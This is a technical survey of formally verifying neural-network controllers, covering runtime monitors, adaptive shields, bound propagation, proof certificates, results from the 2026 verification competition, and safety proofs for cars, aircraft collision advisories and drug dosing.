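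The checker assumes, without checking, that every statement of real arithmetic used in the proof is true, such as "if d ≥ εV and v ≤ V, then d ≥ εv" for non-negative ε. Bohrer and colleagues found that checking the solver's answers would take too much computation, so the solver stays in the trusted base. If it accepted a single false statement, the proof could establish a false theorem, and the later stages would carry the mistake into machine code. The link between Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, the proof assistant used with CakeML, also depends on definitions translated by hand.

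### Guarding a neural network

The method works for any neural network because the statement `v := *` leaves the choice of speed open, and the monitor needs only the network's output. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. A later proof that the network always passes the monitor's test would make the fallback unnecessary. Learned certificates can also supply such tests.

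The monitor can also guard a network during training. *Safe AI for CPS*, by Fulton and Platzer, describes an algorithm called Justified Speculative Control. While the model fits the observed motion, a reinforcement learner may choose only actions that pass the controller test. Every policy it can learn is then safe, provided the differential equations are accurate. When the model stops fitting, the algorithm allows every action and rewards the learner for bringing the observations closer to the model's predictions. In experiments this quickly returned the system to known safe states, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

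The method moves the difficulty from the network to the physical system, because someone must find a fallback that is safe from every state in the invariant. This is harder for a vehicle with limited brakes than for a robot that stops at once, and harder still for an aircraft. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) models a vehicle that accelerates, steers and follows a path of straight lines and arcs to within a tolerance. The safety proof took 279 interactions with KeYmaera X, and a further proof that the vehicle can reach its goal took 589. People were needed mainly to find the invariants.

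The team then ran the monitor in AirSim, a realistic driving simulator whose physics is more complicated than the proved model. With a tolerance of 1 m, the three controllers that steered in proportion to their error gave these results:

| Course | Average speed (m/s) | Controller test failed | Plant test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 6.3 to 12.6 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 8 to 14% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 to 4.7 | 1.0 to 4.7% | 4 to 11% |
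| Large clover | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |

No run violated the safety condition. But on the clover course the plant test failed about two-thirds of the time, so the theorem covered only a minority of the drive, and the lack of violations there is ordinary simulation evidence. On the other two courses, the fastest controller failed the plant test more often than the slowest. Bohrer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and staying within the model. A wider tolerance would make the test pass more often but weaken the guarantee about where the vehicle is.

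Kopylov and colleagues built a similar safety net for a neural network that steers the MRZR, an off-road military vehicle. In a simple simulation, the network reached over 99% of the feasible waypoints, and the safety net worked. The real vehicle responded less quickly and accurately than the simulated one, so the team retrained the network in a more accurate simulation. The proof was harder to adapt. Its model assumes that steering takes effect instantly, so the safety net did not apply to the real vehicle.

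That proof took several person-months and was, as far as Kopylov and colleagues knew, the largest safety proof in KeYmaera X. Their first definition of a safe state rejected so many of the route planner's waypoints that they had to relax it and prove the theorems again.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies the method to a larger system, combining a dL model with runtime monitoring for the controller of Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle's load, tyres or software may change once it is in service. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) therefore requires the shield's assumptions to stay consistent with the system as it evolves, and treats the learned controller's behaviour as a separate question.

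### Shields that learn about the plant

A designer who does not know the plant exactly can prove safety for the worst case, but the resulting monitor may intervene far too often. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the unknown quantities in the proof as symbols and uses measurements to narrow their bounds while the system runs.

In one of their examples, a train must stop before a point e on the track. The controller commands an acceleration u, where the strongest braking is u = -B, but the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ. The numbers θ and φ are unknown. The shield has a lower bound θₗ on θ and an upper bound φᵤ on φ, so full braking slows the train at a rate of at least θₗB - φᵤ. As long as this rate is positive, a train at position x with speed v is safe if

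x + v²/(2(θₗB - φᵤ)) ≤ e.

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s and B = 1 m/s². If the designer knows only that θ is at least 0.5 and φ is at most 0.1 m/s², the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 m/s² and the train needs 500 m to stop. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05 m/s², the guaranteed rate becomes 0.85 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to about 235 m. The network can then control the train for about another 265 m before the shield intervenes. The original theorem still applies because it holds for all valid bounds.

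The framework requires that tighter bounds can only enlarge the invariant. Otherwise, a measurement that tightened the bounds could by itself turn a safe state into an unsafe one, leaving the train outside the invariant. The requirement holds for the train because a higher guaranteed braking rate shortens the stopping distance.

The bounds come from noisy measurements of the actual acceleration. Dividing the difference between two measurements by the difference between the two commands gives an estimate of θ in which φ cancels out. Combining many such estimates reduces the noise. The user must prove that each formula for updating a bound is valid, and the framework handles the statistics. A run of unlucky measurements can still produce a wrong bound, so the final guarantee is probabilistic, unlike VeriPhy's. Feng and colleagues also let the learning agent decide how to allocate its "safety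 budget" among these inferences.

The unknown can also be a function, such as the slope of the track ahead. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope adds at position x, and suppose it changes by at most k per metre. A bound on f at one position then gives a weaker bound at any other position, larger by k times the distance. For example, with k = 0.0001 and a current bound of 0.02 m/s², the slope 200 m ahead can add at most 0.04 m/s². The shield therefore doesn't have to assume the steepest possible slope everywhere. Its bound must also stay valid at every instant while the train moves between decisions, so in the model the bound grows at the rate kv, where v is the train's speed.

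These shields still depend on assumptions that the measurements alone cannot establish. The proof assumes that θ is constant and that the noise is normally distributed with a known spread. If ice weakens the brakes after the train has measured them, θₗ may be higher than the true θ, in which case the shield will let the train pass the last point from which it could stop in time.

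## Proving bounds on a neural network's output

A network verifier tries to prove, before the machine runs, that every input in a given region produces an acceptable output. A runtime monitor instead tests outputs one at a time during operation. The region is usually a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit on each input variable. The verifier reports that the bound holds for the whole box, that it fails at a particular input, or that the result is "unknown".

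### A two-unit network by hand

Engineers call a network's on/off units ReLUs, short for rectified linear units, and write ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The following network has two of them:

y = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1)

Let x be the robot's distance d from the wall in units of 5.5 cm, and y its speed v in units of 25 cm/s. For x ≥ 0, this network then computes the safe control law v = min(25, d/0.22). The speed limit becomes y ≤ 1, and the condition for not hitting the wall becomes y ≤ x. Suppose x ranges from 0 to 2, which covers distances up to 11 cm.

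Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each operation in the network, in order. For example, if y = ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) and x lies in [0, 2], then ReLU(x) also lies in [0, 2]. Since x - 1 lies in [-1, 1], ReLU(x - 1) lies in [0, 1]. The computed interval for y is therefore [0 - 1, 2 - 0] = [-1, 2], which is too wide to prove y ≤ 1. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second. The method can't exclude this impossible case because it bounds the two terms separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same x.

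Linear bound propagation keeps the link by writing each limit as a formula in x. The first unit's input is never negative, so its output is exactly x. Let h be the second unit's output. It is at least x - 1, and it never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the box, so h ≤ x/2. Since y = x - h,

x/2 ≤ y ≤ x - (x - 1) = 1.

This gives the range [0, 1], which is exact. The wall condition follows from h ≥ 0, because then y = x - h ≤ x.

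Splitting on the sign of x - 1 confirms the result. If x ≤ 1, then h = 0 and y = x, which is between 0 and 1. If x ≥ 1, then h = x - 1 and y = 1.

The bound depends on which line the verifier draws below h. Every line α(x - 1) with α between 0 and 1 is valid and gives y ≤ 2 - α on this box. With α = 1 the verifier proves that the speed limit holds, but with α = 0 the bound is no tighter than the one from intervals.

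### Branch-and-bound

An inexact sensor can report a negative distance, so suppose x ranges from -1 to 2. The first unit can now be on or off, and the best line above it is 2(x + 1)/3. The upper bound becomes

y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 - α(x - 1).

The best choice is α = 2/3, which gives y ≤ 4/3, so no choice of α proves y ≤ 1. Splitting the box at x = 0 makes it possible to prove this bound. For x ≤ 0 both units are off and y = 0, and for x ≥ 0 the earlier proof applies.

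Branch-and-bound repeats this step automatically:

1. Compute bounds for the box. If they prove the requirement, discard the box.
2. Otherwise, look for an input in the box that breaks the requirement. If there is one, report it and stop.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two or fix one unit as on or off, and treat each part in the same way.

If no parts remain, the requirement holds. With ReLU units, the procedure must end if it keeps fixing units, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a single linear formula and linear programming can determine exactly whether the requirement holds. A verifier is practical only if its bounds discard most of the on/off patterns early.

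### Constraint solvers and bound propagators

Some verifiers treat the question as a system of constraints. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how Reluplex and its successor Marabou do this. The tool writes the weights as linear equations, gives every variable a lower and an upper limit, and adds the negation of the requirement. It then solves the linear part, ignoring the ReLUs. If there is no solution, the requirement holds. If there is a solution that also obeys the ReLUs, it violates the requirement. Otherwise, the tool splits on one ReLU and solves both cases.

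The other family propagates bounds, and its best-known member is α,β-CROWN. To prove F(x) > 0 on a box, it computes a linear function below F and finds that function's minimum, which takes one multiplication per input. The α stands for adjustable slopes like the one in the worked example, and the β part includes a split's on/off choices in the bounds. These operations run well on graphics processors, and according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the tool can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at once.

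Some tools use methods from both families. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a constraint solver, and that NeuralSAT combines a solver's search with bound propagation.

### Real inputs, finitely many checks

The claim "y ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 2" covers a continuum of inputs, but a program can check it in finitely many steps. There are finitely many on/off patterns, and each gives a linear system with rational coefficients, because every number a computer stores in full is rational. A program can decide exactly whether such a system has a solution. The proof needs no margin between the output and the bound. In the worked example, y equals 1 for every x from 1 to 2, and exact arithmetic still confirms y ≤ 1.

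The number of patterns is the main difficulty. Verifying ReLU networks against linear requirements is NP-complete. It is hard because the networks can encode 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "a or b or not c" can be encoded as the unit ReLU(c - a - b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the encoding adds the term ReLU(a) - 2·ReLU(a - 1/2) for each variable a, which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. All the clauses can be true together exactly when some input makes all these quantities 0, so a fast verifier would also be a fast 3-SAT solver.

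Ladner and colleagues include a test of this kind, with 100 networks built from formulas that have known answers and up to 100 variables. Four tools solved every one.

Sigmoid and tanh units are curved, so fixing each unit's sign no longer makes the network linear. They also involve the exponential function, which Tarski's algorithm cannot handle. Tarski left open whether any algorithm could decide formulas with exponentials, and Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true.

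In practice, verifiers enclose each curve between two lines and shrink the boxes until the lines are close enough. This works if the requirement holds with a margin, but can otherwise run forever. For example, the sigmoid σ satisfies σ(x) + σ(-x) = 1 for every x. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets an upper bound above 1 on every box, however small, so it can prove that the sum is at most 1.001 but never that it is at most 1. A controller with sigmoid or tanh units therefore needs a numerical margin that an exact method for ReLU networks doesn't need.

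### Multipliers as a certificate

When a bound holds, the verifier's linear reasoning leaves a short certificate. In the worked example with x from 0 to 2, an input with y > 1 would have to satisfy

- y = x - h,
- h ≥ x - 1,
- y > 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives y + h > x, which contradicts the equation. The certificate is the list of multipliers for the constraints, here 1 for each. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear equations and inequalities has no solution. A checker only has to multiply, add and compare. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that with exact fractions, checking time grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

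If the verifier had to split the problem into cases, each branch of the certificate tree ends in its own list of multipliers. For x from -1 to 2, the branch x ≥ 0 uses the multipliers above. In the branch x ≤ 0, the first unit is off, so the constraints are y = -h, h ≥ 0 and y > 1, which add up to the contradiction 0 > 1. The checker must also confirm that the branches cover every case.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits in these trees, and with it the size of the proof, can be exponential in the number of units. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shortens Marabou's proofs by deleting lemmas that the tool derived during its search but never needed.

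### A verified checker for Marabou's proofs

Marabou already had a checker for its certificates, but it was an unverified C++ program that used rounded arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker that computes with exact fractions. They wrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the program they proved correct is also the one they run.

The theorem states that if the checker accepts a tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. At the end of each branch, the proof uses the easy half of Farkas' lemma, that valid multipliers rule out a solution. At each split, it shows that any solution must fall into one of the two cases. The theorem covers only the constraints, so the step that turns a network file into constraints must still be trusted. The constraints use only = and ≥, so a user would refute y ≥ 1.01, for example, rather than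 y > 1.

The team tested the checker on a network with 137 ReLUs that predicts vehicle collisions and a robot navigation controller with 32. It accepted all the proofs they gave it:

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's average solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average check in C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average check in Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

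Checking a proof in Imandra took more than four times as long as finding it. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to simple data structures that are easy to reason about but slow. They left out proofs of 5 MB or more. They also switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts for tightening bounds, because the checker could not yet confirm them. The results show that verified checking works for small controllers, but not that it can keep up with a verifier running at full speed.

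### A certifier that is itself proved correct

Another approach avoids certificates by verifying the program that computes the bound, which is feasible if the program is simple. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* for networks that choose the highest-scoring option. An output is robust at distance ε if no input within ε of the current input changes the choice.

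The certifier computes a Lipschitz bound L for the difference between each pair of scores. For a given output, it checks that the highest score exceeds every other score by more than εL. With L = 4 and ε = 0.3, for example, the lead must be more than 1.2. To find L, the certifier takes the largest factor by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and multiplies these factors. This is quick, but the bound can be larger than necessary. For the two-unit network above, it gives √2 × √2 = 2, although y never changes faster than x.

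Tobler and colleagues proved the code correct in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, taking a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. In the process they found serious faults in an earlier, unverified certifier. One fault made it certify any output whose scores were all equal. Another let an attacker rescale the weights of a digit-recognition network so that the certifier computed an L that was far too small. The certifier then reported 98.42% of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at distance 1.58. The team found inputs that changed the network's answer for 8,682 of the certified images.

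On a network trained to have small Lipschitz bounds, the verified certifier was almost as precise as the unverified one, certifying 95.74% of the test images at distance 0.3 compared with 95.76%. Each check took about 8 milliseconds, but computing the bounds beforehand took 20 minutes for a network that classifies clothing images and hours for one that classifies colour photographs.

The certifier doesn't accept bias terms, the constants a network adds before each unit, so it could not process even the worked example, where the "- 1" is a bias term. It also covers only one output at a time, so it is closer to a runtime monitor than to a proof about every state a controller might encounter.

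### Bound propagation in a proof assistant

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings both kinds of bound propagation into the proof assistant Lean. It uses a single definition of a network to run it, train it and compute bounds on it. This removes a common source of error, since a network's meaning can change when one program exports it and another reads it. Outside tools may propose tighter bounds, but *TorchLean* accepts them only if Lean confirms them.

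Formally checked bounds are still less precise than unchecked ones. On 30 robustness questions about a digit-recognition network, interval bounds proved robustness in none, linear bounds computed in Lean in 6, and an unchecked α-CROWN program in 13. The Lean run used ordinary rounded arithmetic, which Lean's small trusted core can't check, so those 6 results are weaker than fully proved theorems.

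Farkas multipliers are also spreading in general-purpose solvers. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, extended the solver z3 to write certificates that include these multipliers, and had AI agents write and verify two separate checkers for the format. Together with a separate chain for machine-level arithmetic, the checkers certified all 3,726 queries from a set of program-verification tasks, none of which involved neural networks. The project also found soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers.

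### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which organisers run verifiers on the same networks with the same time limits. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

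Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 penalised answers across eight tools. The count includes both wrong verdicts and missing or invalid counterexamples, so it doesn't measure how often the tools falsely claimed safety. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. Vibecheck and four other tools had none.

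A tool's clean record in the contest is weak evidence that its answers are correct, because a false "holds" loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On 200 questions about small vision networks, ACT reported that every bound holds, while the runner-up, α,β-CROWN, proved only 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most cases with easily found counterexamples, so the results do not establish whether the other 77 answers are right. SobolBox searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and reports that a bound holds if the extremes it finds are within that bound. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but they earned the same points as proofs.

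Two good tools can disagree without penalty. On 50 questions about a cruise controller, α,β-CROWN reported 34 bounds as true and 16 as violated, while PyRAT reported 17 as violated, so they must have disagreed on at least one. The rules allow this when a counterexample misses the bound by no more than 0.0001, a difference that rounding can cause.

Contest entrants must supply a counterexample for each violation they report, but not a proof for each bound they report as holding. The organisers call such proofs a long-term goal.

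### Network sizes for control

In the same contest, α,β-CROWN settled every question in the four main-track benchmarks closest to control:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 |

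Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units. Some verification questions about these networks originally took days to answer, but three tools now answer all 186 within 116 seconds each.

The contest also includes much larger networks, but results on them are weak evidence that controllers of that size can be verified. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 bounds for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each bound covered only limited changes to one picture, so many units stayed on or off throughout the box. A safety certificate for a controller must hold over the whole range of states, so far more units can switch. The network must also include a model of the plant, because the certificate depends on the next state as well as the controller's output. The quadrotor benchmark has the fewest parameters in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true bounds.

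## Joining the network's bounds to a proof with no time limit

A verified bound on a network's output covers one decision at a time. To show that the machine stays safe however long it runs, someone must also prove that no sequence of decisions within the bound can lead to an unsafe state.

### Two proofs that meet at one condition

Daggitt and colleagues write the closed loop as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is the physical world. Let Φ be the safety property. Their argument uses a condition ψ on controllers and needs two proofs:

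1. The network N satisfies ψ.
2. For every function f that satisfies ψ, the system W(S(f)) satisfies Φ.

Substituting N for f shows that W(S(N)) satisfies Φ. A network verifier produces the first proof without modeling the plant or the passage of time. A theorem prover produces the second, which can use induction over control steps, so its conclusion has no time limit. The second proof doesn't use the network's weights, so engineers who retrain the network only have to redo the first.

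For the robot that drives towards a wall, ψ is the earlier condition that 0 ≤ f(d) ≤ 25 and f(d) ≤ d/0.22, for every distance d from 0 to 11 cm. The two-unit network from the previous section satisfies it, and no controller that satisfies it drives past the wall. The system proof must also show that the robot stays within this range, because the verifier checked the network only there. A robot that starts within 11 cm of the wall stays in the range because its distance from the wall never increases.

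### Choosing the condition

The usual way to find ψ is to start from an invariant and derive the condition that the controller's output must satisfy to keep the next state in the invariant. This condition often involves quantities that the network does not receive, or has a form that the verifier does not accept, so it may need further work.

If ψ is too weak, the system proof fails. The bound f(d) ≤ 25 is easy to verify, but a controller that always outputs 25 satisfies it and drives into the wall.

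If ψ is too strong, a safe network can fail it. For example, the robot's original rule allows only speed 0 below 5.5 cm. The two-unit network outputs 10 cm/s at 2.2 cm, which is safe but breaks the rule. Proving the system safe under the looser condition f(d) ≤ d/0.22 solves this problem.

A contradictory ψ is harder to notice. For example, someone might add a reserve of 1 cm/s and require both f(d) ≥ 0 and f(d) ≤ d/0.22 - 1. At d = 0 no number satisfies both, so no function satisfies ψ. The claim about "every function that satisfies ψ" is then vacuously true, and a theorem prover will accept it. Only the verifier's failure to confirm ψ reveals the mistake, so a project should show at least one network that passes.

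### A car in crosswind

Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore posed a small control problem in 1990 that Daggitt and colleagues adapt by replacing the hand-written controller with a network. A car drives along a straight road that extends 3 units to either side of the centre line. At each step:

- the wind speed changes by at most 1;
- the car's sideways position changes by its sideways velocity plus the wind speed;
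- the sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25;
- the network reads the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and the car adds the output N(x) to its velocity.

The condition on the network is that whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25,

|N(x) + 2x₀ - x₁| < 1.25.

To see why this is enough, let p be the current position and q the previous one. The car has just moved by p - q, which is its old velocity plus the wind speed. Before the next move the network changes the velocity by N(x) and the wind changes by some g between -1 and 1. The next position is therefore

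p + (p - q) + N(x) + g = 2p - q + N(x) + g.

The readings are x₀ = p + e₀ and x₁ = q + e₁, where neither error exceeds 0.25 in size. Substituting them gives

next position = (N(x) + 2x₀ - x₁) + (e₁ - 2e₀) + g.

The first bracket is smaller than 1.25 in size, the second is at most 0.75, and g is at most 1. They add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. If two successive positions are on the road, then both readings are within 3.25, so the condition applies and the next position is also on the road. A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air moves at most 1 unit in its first step, so the induction can begin.

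The constant 1.25 is the largest for which this argument works. With 1.5, the next position could be as far out as 3.25. With 0.001, the system proof would still succeed, but a trained network would have to match the formula x₁ - 2x₀ almost exactly. With 1.25, the network may output anything between -4.25 and -1.75 for readings x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 1.

Daggitt and colleagues modelled time in discrete steps for simplicity, so the theorem covers only the car's position at each step. If the velocity and the wind were constant within each step, the car would move in a straight line between two points on the road and stay on it. But a gust that started and stopped between two steps could push it off. The model also limits how fast the wind speed can change, but not how high it can grow. The car must cancel the wind with an equally large sideways velocity, which could exceed what any real car can reach.

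### Getting the condition from a proved envelope

In the crosswind example a person found ψ by studying the induction step. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, derive it from an existing safety proof, using a method called VerSAILLE. The proof concerns a control envelope, a deliberately loose controller that allows many actions, all of them safe. It comes with a loop invariant, and the ModelPlex method turns the envelope into a runtime monitor. The condition on the network is then

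invariant → monitor.

In every state inside the invariant, the network's output must pass the monitor's test. If the verifier finds no violation, the envelope allows every action the network takes, so the envelope's guarantee applies to the network with no time limit. The guarantee also covers continuous motion, because the original proof did.

Part of the guarantee depends on the range of values on which the network was trained. Teuber and colleagues let the user restrict the model to that range by adding a test to the plant. The model discards runs that fail this test, as it does for any test, so the theorem does not cover a car that leaves the range.

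### Reducing polynomial conditions to linear queries

Conditions derived this way are rarely linear. In the cruise-control model of Teuber and colleagues, p is the gap to the car ahead, v is the rate at which the gap changes, and B is the strongest braking. The invariant is p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v², which says that full braking can still prevent a collision. Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built a procedure called Mosaic that uses such a verifier as a component:

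1. Enclose each polynomial condition between linear ones, and keep the original alongside. With B = 100 and speeds from 50 to 100, for example, p ≥ v²/200 certainly holds if p ≥ 50 and certainly fails if p < 12.5.
2. Divide the inputs into tiles that do not overlap, so that each linear condition on the inputs is either true throughout a tile or false throughout it. Each tile yields one linear query, which lists all the output regions that would be unsafe there.
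3. Run a linear verifier on each query and collect every region of inputs in which it finds a violation.
4. Within each such region the network's units are fixed as on or off, so the network is a single linear formula. Substitute that formula into the original polynomial condition and let a solver decide whether a real violation remains.

The last step removes false alarms caused by the linear enclosures. It is computationally feasible because the formula contains only the network's few inputs, however many units the network has. Teuber and colleagues proved that the whole procedure is sound and complete for networks with ReLU units, polynomial conditions and bounded inputs.

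The tiles keep the number of queries manageable. For one collision-avoidance network, splitting the condition into separate cases could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

On a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, the tool found unsafe actions for about 3% of the inputs. The team twice retrained the network, starting about 13% of the training runs in the regions the tool had listed. The retrained network was safe except at gaps of at most 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. Verifying it for trips of any length took 124 s. Of the four closed-loop tools the team tried on the same problem, only one proved anything, and its proof covered 0.1 s of driving from 0.009% of the states.

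### Collision avoidance

The largest test concerns networks that advise pilots whether to climb or descend. The networks are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Each possible previous piece of advice has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 units. An earlier project had proved an envelope for this problem in differential dynamic logic, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse its invariant.

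They checked every input for which the other aircraft flies level, the height difference is at most 8,000 ft, the pilot's own vertical speed is at most 100 ft/s, and 6 to 40 s remain. They left out the advice "clear of conflict".

| Previous advice | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
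| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network's advice to the pilot changes from climb to descend, and the near collision follows six seconds later. Finding the first counterexample took between 2 minutes and 1.4 hours, and listing the others took most of the remaining time.

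The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact final step because the linear enclosures alone produced false alarms. The two safe results do not make the whole system safe, since either network may give advice that switches control to one of the six unsafe networks. The results also do not extend to aircraft that climb or descend, where a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks in the first rows.

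### Every unsafe input of two highway networks

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied the method to a car on a single-lane highway. The controller runs at least every T seconds and chooses to brake, idle or accelerate. The car ahead may brake at any moment with strength up to B, while the controlled car can count only on a weaker braking strength b. If the positions are x (controlled car) and X (car ahead), the speeds v and V, and the car length L, the invariant requires

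x + v²/(2b) + L < X + V²/(2B).

The two fractions are the stopping distances. At 20 m/s with B = 5 m/s² and b = 4 m/s², the controlled car needs 50 m to stop and the other car 40 m, so their positions must differ by more than L + 10 m.

The derived condition included clocks and accelerations that the network neither receives nor sets. Prebet and colleagues therefore used KeYmaera X to prove it equivalent to a shorter condition on the network's actual inputs and outputs. Measured by proof script size, this took more work than the main safety theorem (326 against 84).

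They then trained two networks and used the tool to list every region of inputs where the condition fails. They ran the simulator from sample inputs in those regions.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 ordinary tests with the car ahead braking | 996 | 0 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes found from the regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
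| Crashes found from the regions, car ahead braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the second network had only two layers of 16 units, faced up to five cars instead of two and could rely on full braking strength. After the team improved the second network's training by making other cars brake suddenly more often, it passed 1,000 ordinary tests without a crash, but the second column shows thousands of crashes in states that those tests had not sampled.

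A counterexample here is an action that the envelope forbids, and not every such action leads to a crash. In 221 cases the simulated car crashed even under emergency braking, which the proof rules out. These crashes came from the simulator, which computes motion by Euler's method, and they disappeared with a smaller time step. In almost all of these cases, though, the network's action still caused a crash.

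The simulator's default settings did not match the written specification either. "Brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would speed up to 15 m/s when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues had to train their networks to control acceleration directly before the theorem could apply. For the first network, they also tried a runtime monitor derived from the same proof, which reduced the 996 crashes to zero.

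### A drug dose at every instant

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman and colleagues verify a vancomycin controller whose plant changes continuously. Daggitt and colleagues test their method on essentially the same design. The network takes the drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs, and has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units.

A dose D raises the concentration after time t by

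C(D, t) = D·kₐ/(V_d(kₐ - kₑ)) · (e^(-kₑt) - e^(-kₐt)),

where kₐ and kₑ are the patient's absorption and elimination rates and V_d is the volume of blood. The Rocq proof starts from this formula rather than from the differential equations behind it, and treats t as any real number, so it covers the peaks between doses.

The condition ψ is that the concentration c at the time of the decision, plus the peak of the new dose, is at most the safe limit. The peak is proportional to the dose, which makes the condition linear in the network's output. In the example that Daggitt and colleagues print, kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V_d = 10 and the limit is 30, so ψ is roughly

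c + 0.0415·N(x) ≤ 30.

At a concentration of 20, for instance, the dose may be at most about 241. The exact factor contains exponentials, which the network verifier cannot represent, so the specification uses fractions slightly above and below them. Rocq proves that these fractions are valid bounds.

The system proof is by induction over doses. It requires the time between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, so when a new dose arrives, all earlier ones are past their peaks and their contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total stays within the limit until the next decision. The Rocq script has about 1,200 lines and uses about 200 library facts. The proof holds for any valid rate constants, so a new patient requires only a new run of the verifier.

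Sirman and colleagues had to change the specification because the verifier, Marabou, cannot handle strict inequalities. A violation of "at most 30" is "more than 30", which is strict, so they required "less than 30" instead. No dose can meet that requirement when the concentration is already 30, so above 99% of the limit they require a dose below 0.001 and count it as zero. The exported network always orders a slightly positive dose, so the guarantee holds at the limit only if the dosing device gives nothing when the order is that small.

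The proven statements have two further limits. First, the verification covers only temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, which excludes a patient with a fever of 40.5 °C. Second, the total concentration in the Rocq theorem includes only the doses that the network has ordered. Drug already in the blood at the start influences the first dose but does not count towards the total afterwards, so the theorem covers the full concentration only for patients who start with none. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

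### How the verdict enters the theorem prover

Both the crosswind car and the drug controller use Vehicle, a language in which the user writes ψ once. Vehicle translates it into an objective for training the network, queries for Marabou, and a file for a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues support four provers and proved the crosswind theorem in each. None of the provers contains the network itself, since earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside provers ran into problems of scale. The network appears as an unknown function, and the verdict appears as something the prover accepts without proof:

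| Prover | Form of the verdict | Link to the stored result |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | a lemma whose "proof" is a call to Vehicle | yes |
| Rocq | an axiom | yes |
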